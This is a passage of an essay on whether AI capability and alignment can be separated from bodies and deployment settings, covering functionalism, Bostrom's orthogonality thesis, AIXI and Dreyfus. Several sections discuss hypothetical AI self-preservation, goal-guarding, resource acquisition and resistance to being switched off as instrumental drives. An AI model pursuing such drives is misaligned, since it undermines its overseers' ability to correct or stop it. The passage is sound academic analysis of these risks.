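# Can AI capability and alignment be separated from embodiment and deployment context?

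## What it means to separate an AI system from its body and its setting

People usually describe an artificial intelligence (AI) system as if its abilities and values belonged to it alone. They say that it writes good software, or that it is honest. Such descriptions leave out the body through which the system senses and acts, if it has one, and the people, tasks and rules around it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued for half a century over whether an account of a mind can omit the body. People who test AI systems now face a related question about whether a good test result predicts how the system will do in a particular setting, such as a hospital or a bank.

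Capability is what a system can do, as shown by its success on tasks under stated conditions. Alignment is how well its behaviour and goals fit a stated target, such as its users' intentions or a set of values. Either can be separated from a body or setting if people can describe, measure or change it without considering that body or setting.

### Functionalism and its critics

The case for leaving the body out grew from functionalism, the doctrine that a pain, belief or desire is defined by its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) traces the idea from Thomas Hobbes, who described reasoning as a kind of calculation in 1651, through Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a test of conversation, to Hilary Putnam's papers of the 1960s. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon introduced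 a version of this idea to AI in 1976 with the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a machine that manipulates symbols by rules has what general intelligence requires. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trace the functionalist camp in AI back to that hypothesis and remark that large language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it, seem to support the hypothesis.

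The critics raised several different objections between the 1970s and the 1990s. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a machine without a body would never learn to cope in the human world. John Searle imagined a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding them. Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine come to be about anything, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, wanted to connect machines to the world through sensors and motors. *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, made the most radical break. In *4E Cognition*, Newen and Gallagher (2026) date enactivism from this book. Enactivism is the view that cognition is the activity by which a self-maintaining organism makes sense of its surroundings.

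Functionalism separates mind from body less than people often suppose. In the encyclopedia's deliberately simple example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to stop, and wincing or moaning. If the firing of certain nerve fibres plays that role in humans, and something made of silicon plays it in Martians, then both humans and Martians can be in pain. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that different materials can realise the same mental state.

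In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) used the octopus to argue that a mind does not depend on any particular material. Anyone who identifies every mental state with a physical and chemical state of the brain has to find, for example, one such state for hunger that mammals and octopuses share. A single mental state with different physical correlates in the two animals would refute the theory, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that someone could find one. His alternative describes an organism by a table that gives, for each combination of an internal state and a set of sensory inputs, the probabilities of the next state and of the motor outputs. Being in pain then means having the right kind of table and receiving the right kind of inputs. But those inputs come from sense organs, some of which normally signal damage to the body, and Putnam assumes that a full description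 also specifies the physical sense organs and motor organs. Showing that a mind needs no body at all would therefore take a further argument.

### What counts as a body

What it means to separate an AI system from its body depends on what counts as a body. A chatbot, a video game character, a warehouse robot and a cat have bodies in different senses or not at all, and an argument that works for the cat may not work for the robot. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, sorted the senses in use at the time by the kind of body each requires. The loosest sense requires no body. Some researchers count a system as embodied in an environment whenever each can disturb the state of the other. A chatbot qualifies, since a user's words change its state and its reply changes the user's. So does a granite outcrop in Antarctica, an example the definition's own proponents gave, because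 the wind and the outcrop disturb each other. Ziemke objects that a definition this wide does not distinguish thinking systems from rocks.

A stricter sense of embodiment requires a physical body. This excludes pure software but still includes chairs and tables. Ma and Narayanan argue that the computer running the software is not a body in the relevant sense, because its physical form does not influence its computations. Other writers require a body of roughly the right shape. Ziemke describes a small wheeled robot built to model how crickets steer towards a sound. Its two microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears. In both the robot and the cricket, that spacing reduced the internal processing needed to respond to the right frequencies, so part of the cricket's apparent cleverness comes from the dimensions of its body.

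A simulated body exists only inside a program, where simulated physics determines what happens when it pushes something or falls over. Researchers disagree about whether having one counts as embodiment. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, proposed that a system is embodied if it has gained competence in the environment in which it developed, and allowed that computer programs might qualify. Ma and Narayanan report a minority view in AI that agents that interact with a well-defined simulation and build their own picture of how it works can become intelligent there.

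In a sensorimotor loop, a system's movements change what it senses, and what it senses guides its next movement. Newen and Gallagher give the example of a device for blind people that turns images from a head-mounted camera into touch on the skin or tongue. After some hours of practice, a user could recognise the shape of a table and the chairs around it, but only if the user controlled the camera's movements. Software can form such a loop without a physical body, as when a program edits a file, runs it and reads the error message. Ziemke declined to list the loop as a separate sense of embodiment because he found it hard to say how a "sensor" or a "motor" differs from any other channel between a system and its surroundings. The same difficulty applies to present-day software agents, which act through tools.

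The most demanding sense of embodiment requires a living body, one that has to keep itself going. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called living things autopoietic, or self-producing, because an organism continually makes its own components, whereas a car or a robot gets them from elsewhere. This requirement rules out every existing robot, however well it sees and walks. Ziemke thought future machines might qualify, for instance through self-repairing materials.

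### Model, scaffold and deployment context

Most AI systems in use have no body in the stricter senses, but every one of them has a setting. Suppose that a tax office puts a language model behind its online helpline. The model is the trained network itself, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that training has fixed. The scaffold is the software around the model: the standing instructions that precede each conversation, the memory of earlier enquiries, the tool that searches the tax code, the window into which people type. The deployment context consists of the callers and their questions, the rules that the office must follow, and the staff who check doubtful answers. In a notation that comes from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, the system's behaviour B depends on all three:

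B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S the scaffold and C the deployment context. The formula by itself settles nothing, since a function may ignore some of its inputs or combine them in a harmless way. Everything turns on the form of f.

A body fits into the formula a little awkwardly. A robot's cameras and arms go most naturally under S, but M also carries traces of bodies and settings, because a language model learns from text written by people with bodies. An experimenter who keeps M fixed and varies S and C can find out what the present surroundings contribute, but not what it took to produce M.

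An example with invented numbers shows how the form of f can matter. Two models, P and Q, use the same scaffold to answer tax questions in an exam, where every question contains all the facts, and on a helpline, where callers leave out facts that matter. Scores are out of 100.

| | Exam | Helpline | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, model P | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Case 1, model Q | 70 | 60 | 10 |
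| Case 2, model P | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| Case 2, model Q | 70 | 65 | 5 |

In case 1, with the scaffold fixed, the score is the sum of one amount for the model and another for the setting: B = m(M) + c(C). P scores ten points higher than Q in every setting, and every model scores ten points lower on the helpline than on the exam. The tax office can therefore choose between P and Q from the exam alone, and once it has tried P on the helpline, it can predict Q's score there. The setting still affects scores when they are separable in this sense, so the office would be wrong to expect 80 from P on the helpline. But it changes every model's score by the same amount, so the office can measure the change with one model and apply it to the rest.

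In case 2 the ranking reverses. P leads by ten points in the exam and trails by ten on the helpline. No sum of the form m(M) + c(C) can produce these scores, because in a sum the gap between P and Q would be the same in both columns. Statisticians call this an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. P loses 25 points between the exam and the helpline and Q loses 5, so the size of the interaction is 25 − 5 = 20. In a sum it would be zero. Which model is better at tax depends on the setting, and averaging the scores does not settle it because both models average 67.5.

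Many cases lie in between. If P fell to 66 on the helpline and Q to 65, the losses would differ (14 points against 5), but P would still be the right choice. An office could therefore use the exam to pick the better model, but not to predict how far ahead P will be on the helpline. Some interactions also depend on the scale. If P drops from 80 to 40 and Q from 60 to 30, they lose different numbers of points, but each loses exactly half, so the setting has the same proportional effect on both. No change of scale that keeps higher scores higher can remove a reversed ranking. The same arithmetic applies to alignment if the score is, for example, the percentage of requests for help with tax fraud that a system refuses.

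### Four claims under one name

A 2006 review of *The Mind Incarnate* reports that the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro used the name "separability thesis" for the assumption that the mind is a largely self-contained part housed in the body. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, if that thesis and multiple realisability are both true, nobody can infer from a description of a mind's capacities what sort of brain or body goes with it. That claim concerns only minds and bodies, whereas separation in arguments about AI covers at least four claims, and people often defend one of them with evidence for another.

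- Possibility: a mind without a body is possible.
- Learning: a system can acquire abilities and values without a body.
- Transfer: results that people measure in one setting hold in another.
- Neutrality: people can specify values without taking anyone's standpoint.

The difference between the possibility claim and the learning claim resembles Newen and Gallagher's distinction between what constitutes a thing and what merely affects it. A motor is part of what makes something a car, while fuel only makes the car run. If a body is part of what makes something a mind, as a motor is for a car, the possibility claim is false. But if a mind needs a body only to come into existence, as a car needs a factory, the possibility claim is true and the learning claim is false.

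Ma and Narayanan lean a little in this direction. They argue that intelligence is possible without a body, and that even a digital agent could learn from experience. But they concede that AI will likely arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent simulated environment is so hard to build. A firmer example would be someone who agrees with Putnam about the octopus and with Dreyfus about learning. In a 1996 passage that Ziemke quotes, Dreyfus called the odds "overwhelming" against a network generalising as people do if it has no up and down and no front and back. Multiple realisability does not answer this objection, because it concerns what a mental state is and leaves open how anything comes to have one. Experiments would have to settle whether Dreyfus was right about the odds.

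It is even easier to accept the learning claim but reject transfer. A model might learn pharmacology entirely from text, earn top marks in a written exam, and then give bad advice on a ward where patients forget to mention their allergies. Vishwarupe and colleagues take roughly this position. They accept that models have measurable properties of their own but deny that those properties determine how a deployed system behaves.

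Now suppose that a model gives exactly the same answers to moral questions wherever anyone uses it. Transfer then holds perfectly, and neutrality can still fail. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, compared a language model's answers with those of people in the World Values Survey, which polls the inhabitants of many countries about their beliefs. One question asked whether respondents would object to having homosexuals as neighbours. Of the countries she compared, the model's answers came closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and lay furthest from those of the Netherlands. Perfect consistency would not have moved the model to a neutral point between them, and it is hard to see where such a point would be. (Johnson doubts transfer as well. She found that small changes in the wording of a question changed what models answered.)

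The four claims also do not form a sequence in which each depends on the one before. Someone who rejects the possibility claim because they believe that only living things have minds can still expect a chess program to play as well in Lima as in Oslo.

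## The case for separating intelligence and goals from any body

The best-known arguments for separation are about what kinds of mind could exist. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that an artificial mind with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argued that a mind could think without ever having had senses. When they discuss learning or behaviour in a new setting, both philosophers mostly warn against assuming too much.

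### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom begins by cautioning against imagining machines as people. The brains of Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, were nearly identical in structure, however different the two seem to us. Human minds would form one small cluster in the space of all possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about things like food, injury or offspring, because evolution tends to produce such concerns. An artificial mind need not care about any of them. Its only final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the decimals of pi forever.

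The argument depends on a narrow definition of intelligence. Bostrom uses the word to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. Someone could use the same skill to plan famine relief or a bank robbery. He therefore pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, on which each point represents a logically possible agent. His orthogonality thesis is that, with few exceptions, how intelligent an agent is places no limit in principle on what its final goal could be.

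He allows that some combinations of intelligence and goals may not occur. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal can hardly count as an agent's own unless it is connected to how the agent makes decisions, and that connection may take processing power. An agent that urgently wants to be stupid and can rewrite itself might not stay intelligent for long.

An obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see that counting sand is pointless and stop. David Hume gave one answer in the eighteenth century. He thought that beliefs alone, even beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an agent could know everything about what is worth doing and carry on counting. Bostrom accepts the support but does not rely on it. Suppose that Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. The thesis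 could still be true in any of three ways:

- The agent has a standing desire strong enough to override whatever those beliefs motivate.
- The agent is extremely intelligent but never acquires the beliefs in question.
- The agent is so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, and its makers can still get it to pursue any given goal.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers intend. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom takes no side, because his argument requires only that such a man could be a superb planner. Bostrom similarly argues that even if everyone who fully understood moral facts would act on them, a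 superb planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them fully.

The thesis is hard to refute partly because its claim is so limited. In a footnote, Bostrom points out that a combination of intelligence and goal may be logically possible without being easy to build. For example, someone might know how to build a superintelligent agent, one far beyond human ability, without knowing how to give it a goal that respects human beings.

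### Instrumental convergence

Even if an intelligent agent could want anything, Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, makes some of its behavior predictable. Certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them whatever they ultimately want. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent that wants just 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources after making them, to check repeatedly that there really are 32, if no other action would serve its goal better.

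These intermediate goals depend on an agent's circumstances. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for intelligence of its own. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Circumstances can also reverse how an agent treats people. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi. It cooperates with humans as long as that gets it more decimals, but would stop at once if it expected to get more by destroying humanity. In the notation B = f(M, S, C), the goal is part of M and stays the same, but the behaviour B changes because the context C does. Orthogonality therefore doesn't support the transfer claim. A person can believe that goals are independent of intelligence and still follow Bostrom's advice not to trust good behaviour seen in only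 one setting.

Bostrom applies the same reasoning to bodies. Humans usually value survival for its own sake. A software agent that can easily switch bodies or copy itself need not care whether a particular machine or running copy continues to exist. It has more reason to protect its final goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if some future agent still has it. Bostrom suggests that, for some purposes, it might be better to distinguish such agents by their final values than by their bodies, memories or abilities.

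Orthogonality implies that an agent need not care about its body, but it permits an agent whose final goal is to preserve its present left arm. The argument also assumes that a goal stays the same when it moves from one body to another, which an enactivist would dispute.

### Armstrong's constructive argument

Bostrom mostly describes the graph and asks the reader to agree that its points are possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tries to show how someone could fill them in. He first concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not remain intelligent, and it is hard to see how it became intelligent. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and cripplingly complex goals, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent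 agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining final goals. He makes no claim about whether an agent could drift freely from one goal to another.

Armstrong's first step uses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. As *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains, AIXI does not know what program is producing its observations and rewards. It considers all the programs that might be, eliminates those that conflict with what it has seen, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but its procedure is the same whatever earns the reward, so Armstrong can pair it with any goal that someone can measure.

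He then extends the argument to agents that could physically exist. He imagines asking an agent like AIXI, which is physically impossible because of the resources it needs, to design an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue some goal G. If it succeeds, a highly intelligent agent with goal G is physically possible.

Armstrong says that anyone who denies this must hold that, for some goal G, the super-agent would fail, and so would a human society with a million years and enormous resources. They must also hold that no reward training or evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent with that goal. He finds these claims extraordinarily strong, but acknowledges that they all follow from denying that an efficient agent with goal G can exist. The list therefore shows how much a denier must accept, but adds little independent evidence. Someone who thinks that only living things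 have goals could accept the whole list for lifeless machines.

Armstrong's designs for particular machines are more persuasive because they show where intelligence and goals would be separated. In one, he copies the situation of a person with a gun to their head, who will put all their ability into almost any task. One part of the machine, which can be quite stupid, measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the other part if there is none. The other part is capable, and its overriding goal is survival. Together they form a capable system that pursues whatever the stupid part can measure.

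His argument for superhuman intelligence uses an Oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the likely consequences of actions. An ordinary AI with goal G could ask the Oracle what each available action would lead to, then pick the one that serves G best. Together, the two would form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible would have to deny that anyone could build the Oracle, or explain why its forecasts would become useless to an AI with the wrong goal.

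None of these designs shows that the agent can do without a body. To avoid worrying about robot bodies, Armstrong limits his human-level AI to tasks that someone could do over the internet. He also says that measuring a goal raises the symbol grounding problem, and that he will ignore it. The gunman has to recognise a paperclip, and Armstrong assumes that somebody has already solved that problem.

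### A thinker without senses

Critics often argue that language models do not think because they lack senses and genuine thought requires senses. Chalmers disputes the second premise, which he calls the sense-thought thesis. It holds that a thinker must have had the capacity to sense at some time. He defines sensing broadly to make the thesis as easy as possible to defend. A system senses if it takes in information from outside, has sensory experience, or represents things in an analog, picture-like way. Awareness of one's own body also counts.

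He asks whether any possible being could develop the ability to think without senses. He thinks a human born with no working senses very likely would not.

An early version of the idea comes from Avicenna, who in the eleventh century imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they could not touch. Avicenna was sure that the man would affirm his own existence. As Chalmers notes, the man is still able to see and feel but has no opportunity to, so he is an imperfect example of a thinker without senses. Chalmers prefers the example of an artificial system that has no senses or imagery and thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

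Such a system seems conceivable. According to Chalmers, we should take what seems conceivable to be possible unless we find a defeater, a specific reason why the inference fails. One candidate is that thinking has a hidden essence. Scientists might discover that all thinking involves some underlying state that depends on sensing, much as they discovered that water is H₂O. The arithmetical system would then only be "schminking", which resembles thinking on the surface. Chalmers replies that a being that satisfies everything in our concept of thinking is thinking. Even if we called it schminking, an AI system that schminks would still be on a par with a human who thinks.

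The other candidates come from theories about what thoughts consist of. Chalmers distinguishes a weak version of each theory, about some thoughts, from a strong version, about all thoughts. Only a strong version would rule out the arithmetical thinker. Our concept of red may well consist partly of sensory representation, but it is much harder to believe that our concept of two does. Thinking about water may require some link to actual water, but adding doesn't seem to require anything similar. Chalmers and Andy Clark argued that a notebook can form part of a person's thinking, but they assumed that some thinking happens without such aids. He treats embodied and enactive theories in the same way. On his reading of recent reviews, the evidence from humans favours the weak versions, and for mathematics it points strongly to representations that are not sensory.

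Chalmers calls his replies far from conclusive, and the weakest step is probably the first. The arithmetical thinker is supposed to make judgements, but the thought experiment does not explain what would make it more than a pocket calculator, which gives right answers without judging anything. Someone who holds that judgement requires a living body will say that they have imagined only a very good calculator. Still, critics of the argument have to explain why sensing in particular should matter to arithmetic.

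He concedes that such a mind could not fully possess the concepts red, loud or painful, or practical concepts such as walking and dancing. It might understand space as mathematics, but without the part of our concept that comes from perception. It could not think "that one" about an object in front of it, and probably could not think about Barack Obama, because it would have no connection to him. Its thoughts would mostly be about structure, including logic, mathematics, cause and effect, and hypotheses about quantities that obey certain laws.

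Language would restore some of this. Chalmers imagines a pure thinker that can also receive and produce text. If it reads that Obama was president and comes from Hawaii, it can begin to think about Obama, much as people think about strangers they know only from newspapers. The name links the thinker to Obama because its use traces back partly to him. The thinker would still have only a partial grasp of red. Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses is not enough to show that today's language models don't think, but he does not argue that they do.

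These limits may also affect goals, although Chalmers does not discuss this. Most people would want an AI system to avoid causing pain, and pain is one of the concepts that a mind without senses could not fully possess. Such a mind could aim to reduce pain as functionalists describe it, by its causes and effects. If that description leaves something out, this is a different goal, and a mind without senses has a narrower range of possible final goals than minds in general.

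### Does AIXI need a body?

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, rejects the idea of a mind made of software. He calls this idea computational dualism, comparing it with René Descartes's view that mind and body are two interacting substances. Let f₁ be a program, f₂ the machine that interprets it, and f₃ the world in which it pursues its goals. The resulting behavior is f₃(f₂(f₁)). A program does nothing by itself, so a claim about how well f₁ performs is a claim about f₂(f₁).

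Armstrong uses AIXI to show that goals can vary freely. AIXI favours short programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language, or more formally on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. When the task is only to predict a sequence, this choice hardly matters, because changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this guarantee fails once the agent has to act.

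They showed this by constructing a "dogmatic prior", where a prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with. They take any computable policy, meaning any computable rule for selecting actions, however foolish. They then add to AIXI's list of possible worlds one that behaves normally while the agent obeys the policy but gives zero reward forever once it disobeys. For a small number ε, the added world gets a weight of 1/(1+ε) and the ordinary mixture of worlds gets ε/(1+ε). With ε = 0.1, the weights are about 0.91 and 0.09.

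Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and obeying the policy has an expected reward of 0.2. This holds in the hellish world too, because it treats an obedient agent normally. Disobedience brings nothing in the hellish world and at most 1 in the ordinary ones, so its expected reward is at most 0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. AIXI therefore obeys, even if disobeying would have brought it the full 1. It never finds out, because an obedient agent sees the same things in both kinds of world, so its weights on them do not change. AIXI gives up the policy only when it expects obedience to bring almost no reward.

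Shane Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the reward that an agent achieves across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Which environments count as simpler depends on the universal Turing machine used to measure simplicity. Leike and Hutter conclude that, with a different machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers ways to identify a natural machine, for example by requiring that it be easy to simulate on some reference machine, but observes that somebody then has to choose the reference machine.

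So Bennett is right that AIXI's performance depends on more than AIXI itself. Many people who worry about advanced AI would agree with at least part of this. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* makes the related complaint that AIXI reasons as if it interacts with its environment only through sense data and actions, whereas any real approximation of it would be a physical object that its surroundings could affect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likewise contrasts such an agent with one that is made of the same pieces as the rest of its world and so has to think about itself as part of that world.

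Bennett thinks this bears on goals. He argues in the preprint *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* that a universal Turing machine is a form of embodiment, that every body favours some goals over others, and that intelligence and goals are therefore connected through the body. But in Leike and Hutter's proofs, AIXI always tries to maximise reward, and the machine affects only which worlds it considers likely. Its competence can range from excellent to very poor while its goal stays the same, as orthogonality allows. It is also a stretch to call the machine a body, because it works more like a set of prior assumptions than like arms and eyes.

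Bennett writes in the preprint that every policy can be optimal if we choose the right body, a premise Bostrom could use. If it is true, then for each goal, some combination of program and body pursues it well. Bostrom's thesis requires nothing more, because it is about whole agents.

Two parts of the objection still hold. Bostrom's graph has a single axis for intelligence, as if agents could be ranked without mentioning their goals. If body and goal interact, so that a given body makes an agent excellent at one goal and hopeless at another, the agent's place on that axis depends on how much weight each goal gets. Leike and Hutter give a reason to doubt that any weighting is neutral.

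The other part is how to tell what an agent's goal is. Armstrong suggests informally that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, such as always ending up making ice cream. AIXI with a dogmatic prior could have a policy of making ice cream. It would then meet Armstrong's test for having ice cream as its goal, even though its own formula defines its goal as reward. An observer who saw its behaviour but knew nothing about the machine that sets its prior would get its goal wrong.

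### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but object to its use in the standard argument that AI might destroy humanity. They reconstruct that argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI is a risk to humanity's existence. They think both premises are true if each is read charitably, but that "intelligence" changes meaning between them. The first premise is about general intelligence, like a human's only greater, and humans can reflect on their goals and revise them. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which serves goals it has been given.

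Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier. It considers only the board, and it is no threat to anyone. To become a threat, it would have to reason about things outside the game and notice, for example, that its owners can switch it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can notice this would not also notice that its goal is not worth much. They imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who fear it expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

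Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the line is principled. An agent can be able to consider a thought without being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal. But if "bad" means "fewer wins at Go" to the program, the correct answer is no. Just as greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, it would keep the program from accepting a claim that is false by its own definition of "bad".

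He says the same about reflection on goals. Suppose an AI devoted to paperclips considers switching to preserving ecosystems. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the first AI and every paperclip it finds unless the first AI adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the first AI agrees, the more powerful one will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The first AI rewrites its own goal because doing so will produce more paperclips. Since all of this reasoning serves some goal, Häggström sees no need for a second kind of intelligence.

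Häggström's reply assumes that one goal is better than another only by the standard of some further goal. Müller and Cannon had anticipated this and said that people who warn of the risk should state and defend the assumption. Häggström admits that moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants, leaves part of the matter unsettled.

His defence is also somewhat circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such a brilliant machine could not come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to make paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". This is consistent, but it means that no apparent change in a machine's goals could count against the thesis. It also doesn't help us work out which sort of goal an actual machine has. Humans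 often do not know their own final goals, and Häggström leaves it open whether they have any. The goals of a machine that learned from humans might be just as unsettled.

### Learning abilities and values together

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common they are. A short person can outweigh a tall one, but tall people still tend to weigh more. Similarly, every combination of intelligence and goal might be possible even if the methods people use produce some far more often than others. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by sliding from the modest claim about possibility to a stronger one.

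Armstrong writes that, in practice, the first AIs will come from a specific team that uses specific methods and probably aims at a narrow range of goals. For that team, he sees the thesis mainly as a warning that high intelligence will not produce good goals by itself.

His gunman and his Oracle keep goals in one component and knowledge in another, so an engineer could replace either. Developers instead train a language model by adjusting a single set of weights. The text that teaches a model chemistry also contains arguments about what chemists should refuse to make, and later training that rewards approved answers changes the same weights. Making a model more capable might therefore shift its values, and correcting its values might reduce its abilities, or the two might be nearly independent. All of these outcomes are logically possible. To find out which one occurs, someone would have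 to change one part of the training, hold the rest fixed, and measure both the model's abilities and its values.

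## The case that thinking and caring require a living body

Bostrom's sand-counting machine would use a body only as a tool, and Chalmers's arithmetical thinker has no use for one at all. Critics who doubt that minds could be like this have three main arguments. The argument from skill is that people know what is relevant without following rules, and need bodies to know it. The argument from meaning is that things matter only to a being that has to keep itself alive. The argument from care is that a being that has no needs and cannot die has no basis for valuing anyone else. These arguments often appear together, but someone can accept any one of them and reject the other two. The argument from skill implies that machines without bodies will be bad at ordinary tasks, while the argument from meaning could be right even if they were good at everything.

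### Skill without rules

Many early AI researchers believed that the right program would make a computer genuinely intelligent. Brey (2001) compares this to artificial diamonds, which are genuine diamonds. These researchers usually programmed computers with facts about the world and rules for using them. Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onwards that no machine built this way would have common sense.

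When a customer in a restaurant drops a fork, the waiter brings a clean one without checking whether the fall has changed the price of the soup. A machine that works from a list of facts about the restaurant has to determine which facts the fall might have changed, and which of the rest are relevant to what it should do next. AI researchers call a version of this difficulty the frame problem. Dreyfus argues roughly as follows.

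1. A situation contains indefinitely many facts, and only a few of them are relevant to what someone is doing there.
2. A machine that works from stored facts needs a rule for finding the relevant ones.
3. Which rule to use also depends on the situation, so the machine needs another rule for choosing it, then another for choosing that one, and never gets to the fork.
4. People do get to the fork, so they cannot be working in this way.

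Dreyfus's account of what people do instead comes from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. The waiter sees the fork as something to replace, without consulting an inner description of the room. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* quotes Dreyfus as saying that the meaningful things around us "are the world itself" rather than part of a model inside the head.

Rodney Brooks reached a similar conclusion by building robots. His slogan was that the world is its own best model, and in the 1980s his laboratory at MIT built machines with no central model of the world, only layers of simple behaviour that each connected sensors to motors. The lowest layer might keep a robot from hitting things, the next might make it wander, and a higher one might send it towards distant places, overriding the others when necessary. One robot, Herbert, collected drinks cans from offices.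 Its hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, and its arm drew back whenever the hand closed. If a person put a can in its hand, Herbert would therefore carry it off as if it had found the can on a desk.

Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objected that such robots respond only to fixed features of their surroundings. Herbert would keep collecting cans even if the building were on fire. Dreyfus thought a machine would need something like a human body, with human needs and pleasures, for things to matter to it as they do to us. In the late 1980s, he and his brother Stuart had argued much the same about neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they held that a network that learned for itself would make the associations people make only if it shared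 their needs and emotions and had a humanlike body that could be injured.

That amounts to a fifth step, and the first four do not support it. They are arguments against using rules, and a neural network does not need rules for what is relevant. As Components explains, a programmer who wants a machine to recognise strawberries can try to write down that they are red, dimpled and a bit conical, or can just show it many strawberries.

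Language models have extended this to much of what Dreyfus meant by common sense. Take the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Readers know that "it" means the trophy, and that it would mean the suitcase if "big" were "small". Researchers devised pairs of sentences like these, called Winograd schemas, as a test that a machine without common sense would fail. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) report that researchers now regard the test as obsolete, and that language models have also passed harder versions. Barandiaran and Almendros share much of Dreyfus's outlook, but they describe these models as ending a truce that left games with fixed rules to machines and open conversation, jokes and trips to the grocery to people.

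Dreyfus's argument is easier to test than the other two because he said certain kinds of machines could not do certain things, and machines have since done many of them. A defender can still say that a model trained on human text relies on the sense of relevance people expressed in that text, and will fail where the text doesn't provide it. Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, gives an example from the video game Breakout, in which a player slides a paddle from side to side to bounce a ball at targets. When researchers moved the paddle higher up the screen, a program that had learned the game struggled, while people adjusted quickly. Miller compares the change to controlling one's own hand from a metre away. But people also come to Breakout having played other games, so the program's trouble may owe as much to its narrow training as to its lack of a body.

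Miller also requires much less than Dreyfus did. Miller thinks an agent must be able to sense and change the world it lives in, but no part of it has to be alive. Engineers could probably give a robot both abilities using existing parts. If Dreyfus was right that machines lack a sense of relevance, the danger is mainly incompetence, because people will put a machine in charge of something and it will overlook something as important as a fire.

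### Meaning for a being that must keep itself going

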